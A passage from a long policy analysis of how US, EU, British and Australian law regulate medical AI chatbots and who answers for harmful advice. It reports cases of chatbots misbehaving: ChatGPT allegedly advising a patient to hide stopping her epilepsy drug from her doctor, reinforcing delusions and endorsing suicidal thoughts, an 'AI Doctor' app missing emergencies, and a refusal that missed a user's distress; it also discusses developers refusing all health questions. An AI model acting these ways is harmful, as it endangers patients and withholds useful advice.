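Device makers seem fairly relaxed. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, praised the paper and said that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a reaction to bad actors. Both run companies that already deal with the agency, so clearer rules would be less of a burden for them than for a developer that has never filed an application.

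### Authorising the company

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, has argued for regulating medical AI mainly at the level of the firm. The agency would examine how a company designs, tests and monitors its software, and a company that passed could release products with less review of each one. This appeals to developers who update their models every few weeks. It also avoids having to list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, which is why Weissman and colleagues raised a similar idea.

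The FDA tried a version of this in its Pre-Cert pilot, which began in 2017 with nine companies. In 2022 the agency concluded that it would need new legislation to make such a programme work.

A good company can also make a bad product. ChatGPT Health usually under-triaged the asthma case with test results, while two of OpenAI's general models triaged it correctly every time. Inspecting OpenAI's procedures might not have revealed this difference, but testing each product could have.

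### Licensing the software

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing framework for medical AI in *JAMA* in 2026, and Innolitics lists their article among the works cited in the FDA's discussion paper. Proposals of this kind take the licensing exam, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting from medical training. The FDA has borrowed much of this method but would keep it within device law, where each product still needs an intended use. A licence, by contrast, could presumably cover a whole field, such as primary care, much as a doctor's does.

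An exam result means less for an LLM than for a person. A doctor who passes has also spent years with patients, and examiners can assume she will notice when a frightened patient has left something out. The models in the Oxford trial usually named a relevant condition when given written cases, but they didn't help their users choose better care. A licence based on supervised practice would be more convincing than one based on the exam.

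Chatbots also differ from doctors in scale. A careless doctor endangers her own patients, and a licensing board can suspend her while her colleagues keep working. Suspending a model that hundreds of millions of people consult would cut them all off at once, including those it was helping. Regulators might hesitate to do that, and developers would know that they might.

### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is letting a few companies sell generative devices before it authorises them. Its pilot for digital health devices, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards providers for improving the health of people with chronic conditions. Under the pilot, a manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while it collects and shares data on how its device performs. In return, the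 manufacturer must commit to reducing risks, monitoring the device and seeking authorisation by a set time, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO*.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists the companies that had joined by 21 August 2026: Dexcom; Cadence, which has a tool for adjusting blood pressure drugs; SonderMind, which has an app for depression and anxiety; and Limbic.

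Limbic's Unpacked is the product in the pilot closest to a chatbot that treats people. Medicare patients with depression phone an AI voice agent for twenty-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Licensed clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80.

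Giese describes Limbic's main study, in which 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary LLM, or an LLM inside Limbic's system of checks. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who had produced them. Limbic's version scored 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' competence, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary LLM, and also scored higher than the human therapists. The results for four different underlying models were much more alike with Limbic's checks than without them, which suggests that such a product can keep working when its model is changed.

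The study had experts rate the quality of sessions but did not measure whether anyone recovered, and none of the volunteers reported being at risk of self-harm. The model that flags suicidal thoughts or a risk of violence to others had an F1 score of 0.69, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. If it had as many missed cases as false alarms, it would miss about three in ten risky messages. Limbic's other safeguards may catch some of these, and Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient.

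Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) objects that TEMPO gives companies few concrete benefits, since the FDA could already choose not to enforce its rules, and that the pilot is about as small as Pre-Cert was. A more serious objection is that patients use a device before the FDA has decided that it is safe and effective. Close supervision and the exclusions considerably reduce the risk to patients.

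General-purpose chatbots cannot use TEMPO because they have no defined group of patients, no clinician and no single condition to treat. Someone with suicidal thoughts whom Limbic turns away can still ask ChatGPT for therapy, and none of the conditions that Limbic had to accept apply to ChatGPT.

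## The rules in Europe, Britain and Australia

In the European Union, Britain and Australia, as in the United States, whether a product is a medical device depends first on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can therefore argue that it has not made a medical device. Australia's regulator leaves the least room for that argument. Under its guidance, a developer who discovers that people are getting diagnoses from a general-purpose model must either prevent this or stop supplying the product until it is approved. As of early December 2026, no regulator in the three jurisdictions appears to have formally classified a general-purpose chatbot as a device or taken enforcement action against one under device law.

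### How EU law classifies software

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The intended purpose is the use the manufacturer gives on the label and in the instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The preamble states that general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in health care.

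Europe has no equivalent of the FDA for devices. Manufacturers of most products in the lowest class declare their own compliance. Products in higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to check devices.

Rule 11 of the MDR decides the class for most medical software. If the software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, its class depends on the harm those decisions may cause:

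| Possible harm from the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

Software that monitors the body is in class IIa or IIb, and medical software that neither monitors the body nor informs diagnosis or treatment is in class I. An app that diagnosed bladder infections and prescribed nitrofurantoin would be at least class IIa, and might well be IIb, since a missed kidney infection can put someone in hospital. An app that told people whether a sudden headache was a migraine would probably be class III, for which the manufacturer normally has to run a clinical study. Under EU guidance, the class also depends on how directly the software influences the decision, which softens the rule somewhat.

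A general-purpose chatbot with a medical purpose would have serious difficulty under these rules, because it answers both questions and the whole product falls into the strictest class that applies to either one.

### No exemption for clinicians' software

The MDR has no counterpart to the American exemption for decision-support software used by professionals. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* (Derraz, Breda and colleagues, 2024) compares the two systems for software that suggests treatments to cancer doctors. The EU classes such software as a device of at least moderate risk, while in the US it may not count as a device.

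In 2017, under the previous law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor wants to prescribe, and warns of interactions and excessive doses, was a medical device. It was a device even though only professionals used it and it had no direct effect on the body. Snitem, a French industry group, had brought the case.

The earlier example of software that recommends an epinephrine auto-injector to a doctor at a routine appointment shows the difference. The FDA would probably not enforce its requirements if the doctor could review the basis for the advice. In the EU, the manufacturer would need a notified body's certificate even if the software gave a clear basis for its advice, though that information may help the manufacturer show that the software is safe.

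Derraz and colleagues also compare how the US and the EU treat simple companion apps for cancer patients. US regulators may choose not to enforce device rules for the apps that count as devices, but the EU regulates them as low-risk devices.

### The case for treating chatbots as devices

Stephen Gilbert, a professor at TU Dresden, and four colleagues made the best-known argument for regulation in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. According to the Digital Medicine Society's summary, *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), they observed that people had quickly begun asking chatbots about new symptoms and using them for something like therapy. They concluded that LLMs become medical devices when they "enter the realm of medical decision making", and that regulators must treat them as such.

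Gilbert and his colleagues did not think the chatbots of the time could pass. In a press release from TU Dresden (2023), Gilbert said they failed on bias control, explainability, oversight, validation and transparency. The paper also described how a developer might win approval for an LLM product. The product would need a clear purpose with stated limits, technical controls to keep its answers within those limits, and tests designed for that purpose, possibly including clinical trials. A health professional would make the final decision. That condition would rule out any chatbot that gives diagnoses directly to the public, however accurate.

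In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that equipment for investigating how the body works is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and that being capable of medical use is not enough. The case concerned a system made by the Dutch company BioSemi that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. A competitor, Brain Products, wanted it treated as a medical device. The ruling supports the argument that a product does not legally become a medical device merely because people use it for medical purposes.

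This reply seems to describe current EU law better than Gilbert's argument does. But it protects a developer less once the developer's own promotion describes medical uses, as OpenAI's did with Ayrin Santoso's story, because promotional material helps define a product's intended purpose. Gilbert's argument is more persuasive as a case for changing the law, since a wrong answer is just as dangerous whatever the developer intended.

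The legal position is much clearer when a developer does claim a medical purpose. Derraz and colleagues, who include Gilbert, write that LLM chatbots whose developers claim they give patients medical advice are available in the EU in a way that is "likely illegal".

### An "AI Doctor" with five million downloads

In November 2024, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert searched the web, Google's and Apple's stores, and OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers customised versions of ChatGPT. Their paper, *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (2025), lists 16 LLM health products on or close to the market, with names such as Doctor GPT and Medical diagnosis assistant. None had approval as a medical device in the EU or the US, though not all would need it, since the list includes a tool for writing clinical notes.

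Their main example is Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app from a Hong Kong company. It had more than five million estimated downloads by June 2024 and had been among the 50 most popular free health and fitness apps in the EU's five largest countries. Besides recording blood pressure, it offered an "AI Doctor" that ran on GPT-4. Users could choose among five cartoon specialists, and each message used two credits from a limited supply. When first opened, the app displayed a notice that it was no substitute for professional advice.

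The researchers held three test conversations, which two doctors then assessed:

- **Chest pain.** A user reported chest pain and nausea that got worse on the stairs. The "cardiologist" mentioned angina but recommended making an appointment and resting, when the user needed immediate care.
- **Breathlessness after a long flight.** The "internist" suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. It never mentioned a pulmonary embolism, a well-known danger after long flights.
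- **A family cancer gene.** A user whose sister had died said she carried the same gene and was not sure she could go on. The chatbot said it could not give medical advice and referred her to a professional for information about genetic testing. It missed her distress and possible suicidal thoughts.

Freyer and colleagues classify the app as a medical device because its maker claimed a medical purpose for it. That classification doesn't depend on how often the app was wrong, which three conversations can't show. The third conversation also shows that refusing to answer isn't always safe.

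Freyer and colleagues consider it irresponsible to market products like this one, which present a general model as a medical expert without evidence that it is safe. They recommend against building health products on models that nobody has intended or authorised for health care, which rules out most LLMs on sale. For developers who want to do better, they propose supervised testing under lighter rules, a voluntary alternative route to approval, and an American-style policy of not enforcing the rules on low-risk products. Gilbert holds share options in Ada Health, which makes a symptom-checking app and could gain if regulators removed unapproved rivals, but the conversations with the product discussed here are damaging evidence regardless of that interest.

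The paper contains less about ChatGPT itself, which doesn't call itself a doctor. But six of the 16 products came from the GPT Store, and Freyer and colleagues argue that app stores have a legal duty to stop supplying unsafe medical apps. If they are right, OpenAI may have duties as the store's operator even if ChatGPT is not a medical device. As of January 2025, they had seen no evidence of enforcement in the EU or the US against LLM health products that lacked the required approval.

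### Managing risk without a fixed use

A developer that wants its model approved under the MDR must first define the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then estimate the risks, reduce them and monitor what happens after sale. Onitiu and colleagues call this "forward-walking" and argue that it works badly even for an LLM specialised for medicine.

A hypothetical tool would help family doctors decide which patients to refer for suspected lung cancer. The manufacturer intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, and not for emergencies. A doctor uploads an X-ray and asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess instead. The tool answers, even though the manufacturer's risk analysis may never have considered that condition.

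Attempts to reduce one risk can also expose another. In the same example, the manufacturer trains the model further with human feedback to make its answers more factual. The people checking the answers then find invented symptoms that aren't in the patient's notes, and a wrong diagnosis based on them. Onitiu and colleagues want manufacturers to examine the likely users, tasks and hazards before settling on an intended use.

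This advice is sensible for the lung cancer tool, because a manufacturer could list its users and tasks with some effort. It helps much less with ChatGPT, whose users and tasks are too many to list. The idea that a doctor's prompt can create a new intended use also raises a legal difficulty, because in EU law the manufacturer sets the purpose. The abscess question is better described as foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer still has to plan for.

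Britain's regulator, the MHRA, has met a related problem in its AI Airlock, a programme for testing how device rules apply to AI products. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* notes that the model alone can cause significant shifts in an LLM product's behaviour. It also warns that human oversight can weaken over time, because people may check a device's answers less carefully as they get used to its being right.

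### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies alongside the MDR. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death, so a developer might have to report a case like Bowen Wan's if it happened in Europe. None of these duties requires a developer to show that its chatbot gives good medical advice.

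The requirements for medical devices are stricter. An AI product is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's certificate. Because Rule 11 puts most software for diagnosis and treatment in class IIa or above, most such AI devices will be high-risk. Their makers will need controls on training data, automatic logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. Much of this overlaps with what the MDR already requires.

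Those duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, so the earlier date may apply to them.

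The delay doesn't affect the MDR, so a company that sells an "AI Doctor" in Germany already needs device certification. Freyer and colleagues thought the Act's consequences for LLM health products were unclear and would depend on later guidance. The Act's high-risk rules for devices won't apply to a general-purpose chatbot that is not a device, even in 2028.

### Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) addressed chatbots such as ChatGPT directly in a blog post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). The agency said that general-purpose LLMs whose developers make no medical claims are "unlikely to qualify as medical devices", but that an LLM developed, adapted or directed towards a medical purpose probably does qualify. The MHRA does not appear to have replaced this statement, although it predates ChatGPT Health by almost three years.

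The MHRA's newer guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), covers software that records and summarises medical consultations. Its reasoning is relevant to chatbots because many of these products run on general-purpose LLMs. British law determines a product's intended purpose from its label, instructions and promotional material. The MHRA says that misuse and unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes", which favours developers. For example, ChatGPT doesn't become a medical device just by diagnosing a bladder infection.

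Under the MHRA's guidance, a general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not work if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. Manufacturers should also consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation. The MHRA gives the example of a summarising tool that it considers a device. The tool carries a warning that its "insights" do not replace diagnosis, but the company promotes those insights and they include suggested diagnoses. OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT for health could similarly lead the MHRA to consider it a device, though the guidance is not binding and the MHRA did not write it for chatbots.

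A product that counts as a medical device may still face little scrutiny. Great Britain uses classification rules based on an older EU directive, and companies themselves declare many AI products to be class I, the lowest risk class. Northern Ireland follows the EU's newer Medical Device Regulation (MDR), so the same symptom app could need outside certification in Belfast but not in Liverpool.

Britain's rules may change. A national commission hosted by the MHRA reported in September 2026. It recommended updating the definition of a medical device, addressing the weaknesses of self-declared class I, and fining manufacturers that break the law (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*,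 2026). A new definition could cover general-purpose chatbots, but accepting the recommendation does not settle whether it will.

### Australia

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) takes the firmest position. On its AI page, the TGA gives the example of a developer who releases an LLM for general information and later discovers that people are using it for diagnoses and treatment plans. The developer must then either add controls that prevent health advice, or stop supplying the product, seek approval for the new use and enter it in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods.

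OpenAI already knows that people use ChatGPT for medical advice, so if this applies to ChatGPT, the company would have to stop it from giving that advice or withdraw it from Australia. Instructions alone may not reliably stop the advice, and withdrawal would deprive Australians of a tool they also use for other purposes.

It is less certain that the statute supports the TGA's example. The TGA says on the same page that the manufacturer defines the intended purpose, and Australian law firms describe the test differently. *Same rules, smarter tools* (O'Sullivan, Li and Blendell, 2026) includes how people use the product in practice, while Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software* mentions only material such as technical documents, labels, instructions and marketing. Under Clayton Utz's description, a developer that made no medical claims could argue that people's use of its chatbot had not made it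 a device. O'Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that the TGA's approach has prompted debate among developers of general-purpose tools.

The TGA has begun to look at chatbots specifically. Harradine's July 2026 presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, described a review that was still "in scoping stage". The TGA plans to identify suppliers and explain their obligations to them. Companies would then have to disable any medical device functions or register them. The agency can escalate from warning letters to injunctions, civil penalties and criminal prosecution.

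Harradine's slides cite a 52% under-triage rate for ChatGPT Health. That figure comes from only two medical emergencies, so it is a poor guide to how urgent the problem is.

The TGA's review of digital scribes, which write up consultations, suggests how the chatbot review might go. The agency identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey and examined the 12 most widely used products. Eight had functions that probably made them devices, two needed more information and two were unlikely to be devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that in August, after 12 months of discussions with suppliers, the TGA said it was moving to compliance action and planned no new legislation. On a similar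 timetable, action against chatbots would not come before the second half of 2027.

### The same question in four jurisdictions

Suppose the woman with burning urination asks ChatGPT her question in each jurisdiction, and each time it says she has a bladder infection and should take nitrofurantoin for five days. The table compares ChatGPT, assuming its developer makes no medical claims for it, with two products that a company sells specifically to give this advice.

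| Jurisdiction | General-purpose chatbot | App for patients | Software for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Arguable: the FDA can consider design and known use as well as claims | Device | Not a device if it meets four criteria; a single recommendation may get enforcement discretion |
| European Union | Probably not a device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, class IIa or higher |
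| Great Britain | Unlikely to be a device | Device, possibly self-declared class I | Device if it recommends a diagnosis or treatment; not if it only supplies reference information |
| Australia | The TGA expects the developer to block the advice or seek approval | Device that needs registration | Device, but exempt from registration if it meets certain conditions |

The EU has the strictest rules of the four for doctors' software, but probably not for the woman's conversation with ChatGPT. Her use of ChatGPT does not change the purpose its developer gave it, and the MDR has no direct equivalent of the American rule that a company's knowledge of such use may be evidence of intent. Australia's TGA takes the view that this knowledge triggers the developer's duty to act.

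The assumption about medical claims matters most in the EU and Britain. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT there as a way to find out what a symptom means, the entries in the first column would start to resemble those in the second, regardless of its terms of use. OpenAI would then need approval for a product that users might also ask about chest pain.

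## Who should answer for the output

Four parties could answer for a chatbot's harmful medical advice: the developer that built the chatbot, a deployer that offered it to patients or staff, a clinician who relied on it, and the user who followed the advice. For a public chatbot, the developer is the best choice, because usually no deployer or clinician is involved and users can't test the product. A doctor or hospital that uses a chatbot to treat someone should share responsibility with the developer. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided after a trial whether a developer must pay for an injury from a chatbot's medical advice.

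### The case for and against each party

It makes the most sense to hold a party responsible if it can prevent the harm, or pay for it, without cutting people off from useful advice.

| Test | Developer | Deployer | Clinician | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the model | Trains it and can change or withdraw it | Chooses it and can add instructions and filters | Controls only the questions | Controls only the questions |
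| Knowledge of the patient | Has what the user types or connects | Often has the medical record | Can question and examine the patient | Knows the symptoms but not which ones matter |
| Ability to test | Can test every version on thousands of cases | Can test its own set-up | Can check single answers | Can rarely check anything |
| Ability to insure | Can insure, but one fault may injure many people at once | Usually has liability cover | Has malpractice cover, with possible gaps for AI | Has no practical cover for bad advice |
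| Effect of liability on access | May refuse health questions from everyone | May drop the tool | May avoid the tool | None, but injured users pay for their own losses |

#### Developers

A developer can correct a fault for every user at once and may be able to see a problem that nobody else can. Bowen Wan allegedly hid from her doctor that she planned to stop taking her epilepsy drug, but OpenAI's systems processed every message she sent about it.

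Groups representing health care providers have told the FDA that makers of generative devices should be held responsible for those devices. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, proposes greater liability for systems with less meaningful human review. Strict liability would apply to the most autonomous systems, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of less autonomous systems would get some protection if they disclosed risks and kept records that investigators could check. Nobody has tested this proposal in practice.

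The main objection to holding developers liable is that it could reduce access to medical advice. A developer that pays for every injury, but earns nothing extra when its chatbot sends someone to hospital in time, has a reason to refuse health questions. People who can't afford a doctor would lose the most if it did. This is a good argument against making developers pay for every wrong answer, but not against requiring them to take reasonable care.

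#### Deployers

A hospital that offers a chatbot to patients decides what the chatbot is for and can test it on the questions its patients ask. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that health care institutions should vet AI tools and use them responsibly. She also thinks vendors are responsible for supplying products that keep working, but said in her experience this is "not always happening".

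Deployers can reply that they don't know enough about what they are buying. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that companies using licensed chatbots may have limited visibility into the product and limited control over it. If a developer updates the model, a hospital's earlier tests may no longer apply. A fair division of responsibility would make the hospital answer for choosing, configuring and monitoring the product, and the developer for faults that reasonable testing by the hospital would have missed.

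#### Clinicians

Clinicians have the training to question an answer, and they owe the patient a legal duty. OpenAI relies on this in the terms for its health care product, which require users to apply their own judgement. The California Hospital Association, writing for a coalition of hospitals, doctors and health plans, described clinicians as keeping "full oversight and responsibility" when they use AI.

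But clinicians can catch only the errors they have the time and information to check for. Xu argues that an LLM can support a wrong recommendation with an invented guideline or laboratory result, which makes the error harder to spot. Planted errors misled doctors in the Pakistani trial, which supports this concern.

A defendant can sometimes avoid liability by showing a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between its conduct and the injury. California's Assembly Bill (AB) 2575, as worded in GovBuddy's *AB 2575*, would bar developers and deployers of clinical decision support from arguing that a health care worker's failure to override the software was such a cause. They could still present other evidence about causation.

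The nurses' union behind the bill says it would stop companies from using workers as scapegoats (National Nurses United, *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*). The bill would also protect workers who override the software. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that he read this as shielding a clinician whose override harms a patient. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, replied that clinicians would still have to meet the standard of care. Simon's objection concerns only the protection for overrides, which is separable from the bill's rule about superseding causes. Both houses passed the bill in 2026, and the union's statement came before Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, which was due by 30 September.

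#### Users

Adults may take medical advice from books, websites and relatives, and nobody forces them to follow a chatbot's advice. Developers tell users in their terms not to rely on chatbots for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI made this argument in response to Scott Winters's suit.

A warning works only if the person can act on it. Participants in the Oxford trial could barely tell the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones, and a patient at home has no better way to check. A warning in the terms also doesn't reach everyone at risk, such as a mother whose daughter asks the chatbot on her behalf.

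*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of LLMs that give patients information about long-term conditions. It concluded that the models should only supplement expert advice and that clear accountability is needed. All 24 studies evaluated the models' answers, so they can support the first conclusion but provide little evidence about who should be accountable.

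Most US states already have a compromise called comparative fault, under which a court reduces a claimant's damages by her share of the blame. A court could find that Wan was partly at fault for hiding her plan from her doctor. But her parents allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide it, and if they prove this, her share should be small.

### Product liability

In a US product liability claim, the injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. The first obstacle is that courts have traditionally applied these rules to physical goods, and states still differ on whether they apply to software.

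A 1991 case shows why medical text is particularly difficult to classify. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that tells a woman to take nitrofurantoin gives her information in words, like the book, but also applies data to her particular situation, like the charts.

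In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled on this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her teenage son's suicide. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This only allowed the case to continue. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Because of this distinction, Wan's parents would have a stronger product claim if they challenged ChatGPT's design than if they argued only that its schedule was wrong. They could argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT without a control that stops it from writing plans to give up anti-seizure drugs. As evidence that a safer design was possible, they could point to Google's consultation system, in which a second model checks every reply for medical advice.

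More rulings may come from San Francisco, where a state court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, which also pleads strict liability. None of these cases concerns ordinary medical advice, but they could settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

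### Negligence and malpractice

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether software is a product. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. In *Garcia*, the judge found it plausible that the developer owed a duty because the risks of a humanlike chatbot were foreseeable. In a suit over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Foreseeability should be easier to prove for medical advice, since OpenAI publishes figures on how many people ask for it and tests the quality of the answers.

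A developer's precautions can help it defend a lawsuit. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because it had warned users and worked to reduce hallucinations (Quinn Emanuel, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, 2026). But the person who read the false statement was not harmed by following it. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could reasonably rely on ChatGPT's health answers while advertising that its models outperform doctors.

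The law is much more settled on negligence by clinicians, which is malpractice. A doctor must meet the standard of care whether her information came from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot. It is unclear how courts will apply that standard to AI. They might find a doctor careless for trusting a chatbot, or eventually for failing to consult one. Missouri legislators proposed a bill in 2026 that would have made negligent or excessive reliance on AI a form of malpractice.

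A doctor's involvement may also protect the developer. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device generally has a duty to warn the prescribing doctor, who is supposed to pass the warnings on to the patient. Xu objects that the doctrine assumes the doctor can evaluate the product's risks, while with an LLM the developer is better placed to detect failures. This objection is sound for hidden faults but weaker when the doctor could have quickly checked the answer. It remains undecided whether the doctrine applies to chatbots.

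Classifying a chatbot as a medical device could also affect these claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest device review, blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. The Court had decided in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally does not. A developer whose chatbot received premarket approval might therefore gain protection that OpenAI lacks today, while patients would have to rely more on the FDA's review being sound.

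### Unlicensed practice and consumer protection

Every US state restricts the practice of medicine to people with a licence. Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI tests whether a developer can be found to have broken such a law. The state wants a court order to stop the alleged unlicensed practice, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* reports, citing the complaint, that a user created the character that claimed a licence, which Character.AI can use in its defence.

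ChatGPT doesn't normally claim to have a medical licence, so the people suing OpenAI argue more broadly that recommending a treatment to an individual is practising medicine even without such a claim. Courts have not settled this. A ruling for the plaintiffs would have a serious drawback, because licensing laws don't depend on whether the advice is right. Correctly telling someone with a suspected stroke to go to hospital could break these laws, unless courts distinguished emergency information from treatment.

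Consumer protection law focuses on what a company tells its customers. Florida sued OpenAI over alleged deceptive practices in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), those eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. States can often bring such claims without proving that each customer was harmed. But a court order against misleading advertising might change the advertisements without changing the chatbot's answers.

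### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, usually prevents people from suing Facebook over another user's post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Congress defined a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

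The dispute over whether Section 230 covers chatbots is about who provided the answer. A developer could say that the words derive from the user's question and from other people's writing in the training data. Crowell & Moring argues that Section 230 protects generative AI, citing cases in which courts protected neutral algorithms that recommend or arrange users' posts. Brown reports in *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI* that former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section, thinks it does not cover chatbots.

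Cox has the better argument about most medical advice. When ChatGPT tells a woman that she has a bladder infection, no third party wrote that sentence about her. Boies Schiller Flexner makes the same point about LLMs in general. A chatbot that reproduced a paragraph from a public health website and linked to it would have a stronger claim to protection.

The few rulings so far also point that way. In March 2026 a federal court in California decided *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a case about advertisements that Meta's generative tools had helped make. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter conclude that, if other courts agree, Section 230 may no longer protect platforms from liability for such material. In July a Delaware judge let an activist sue Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot. According to Claims Journal (2026), the judge relied on ordinary defamation law and left the new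 questions about AI for later.

OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests this is because a developer that can win on other grounds has little to gain from risking a bad precedent. In August the federal appeals court for the western states held that the section is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued, according to Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts. A developer that invokes it may therefore now spend longer in court. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the section covers a chatbot's own text.

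Developers can also claim that the First Amendment protects the output as speech. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to accept this at an early stage, and the parties in the mass-shooting case are still arguing about it. A Munich court took a firmer view in 2026, when it temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI search summaries. According to Security Management, the court held that such statements lack free speech protection because an algorithm produces them. Google said it would appeal.

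### The EU's Product Liability Directive

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The EU has settled the question in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The date matters for chatbots because developers replace their models so often. A person injured by a model released in 2027 could use the new rules, but someone injured by a 2025 model probably could not.

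The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which would matter in a case like David Rosenthal's. Several other rules help claimants against a developer:

- **Evidence.** A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
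- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- **Safety rules.** A court presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. An "AI Doctor" app sold without the checks that device law requires could fall under this rule.
- **Other people's mistakes.** A doctor's failure to catch the error doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient, though the patient's own fault can.

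A company that builds a product on someone else's model would usually be liable as the product's manufacturer, and the model's developer could be liable too if a defect in the model caused the harm. Neither can use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person.

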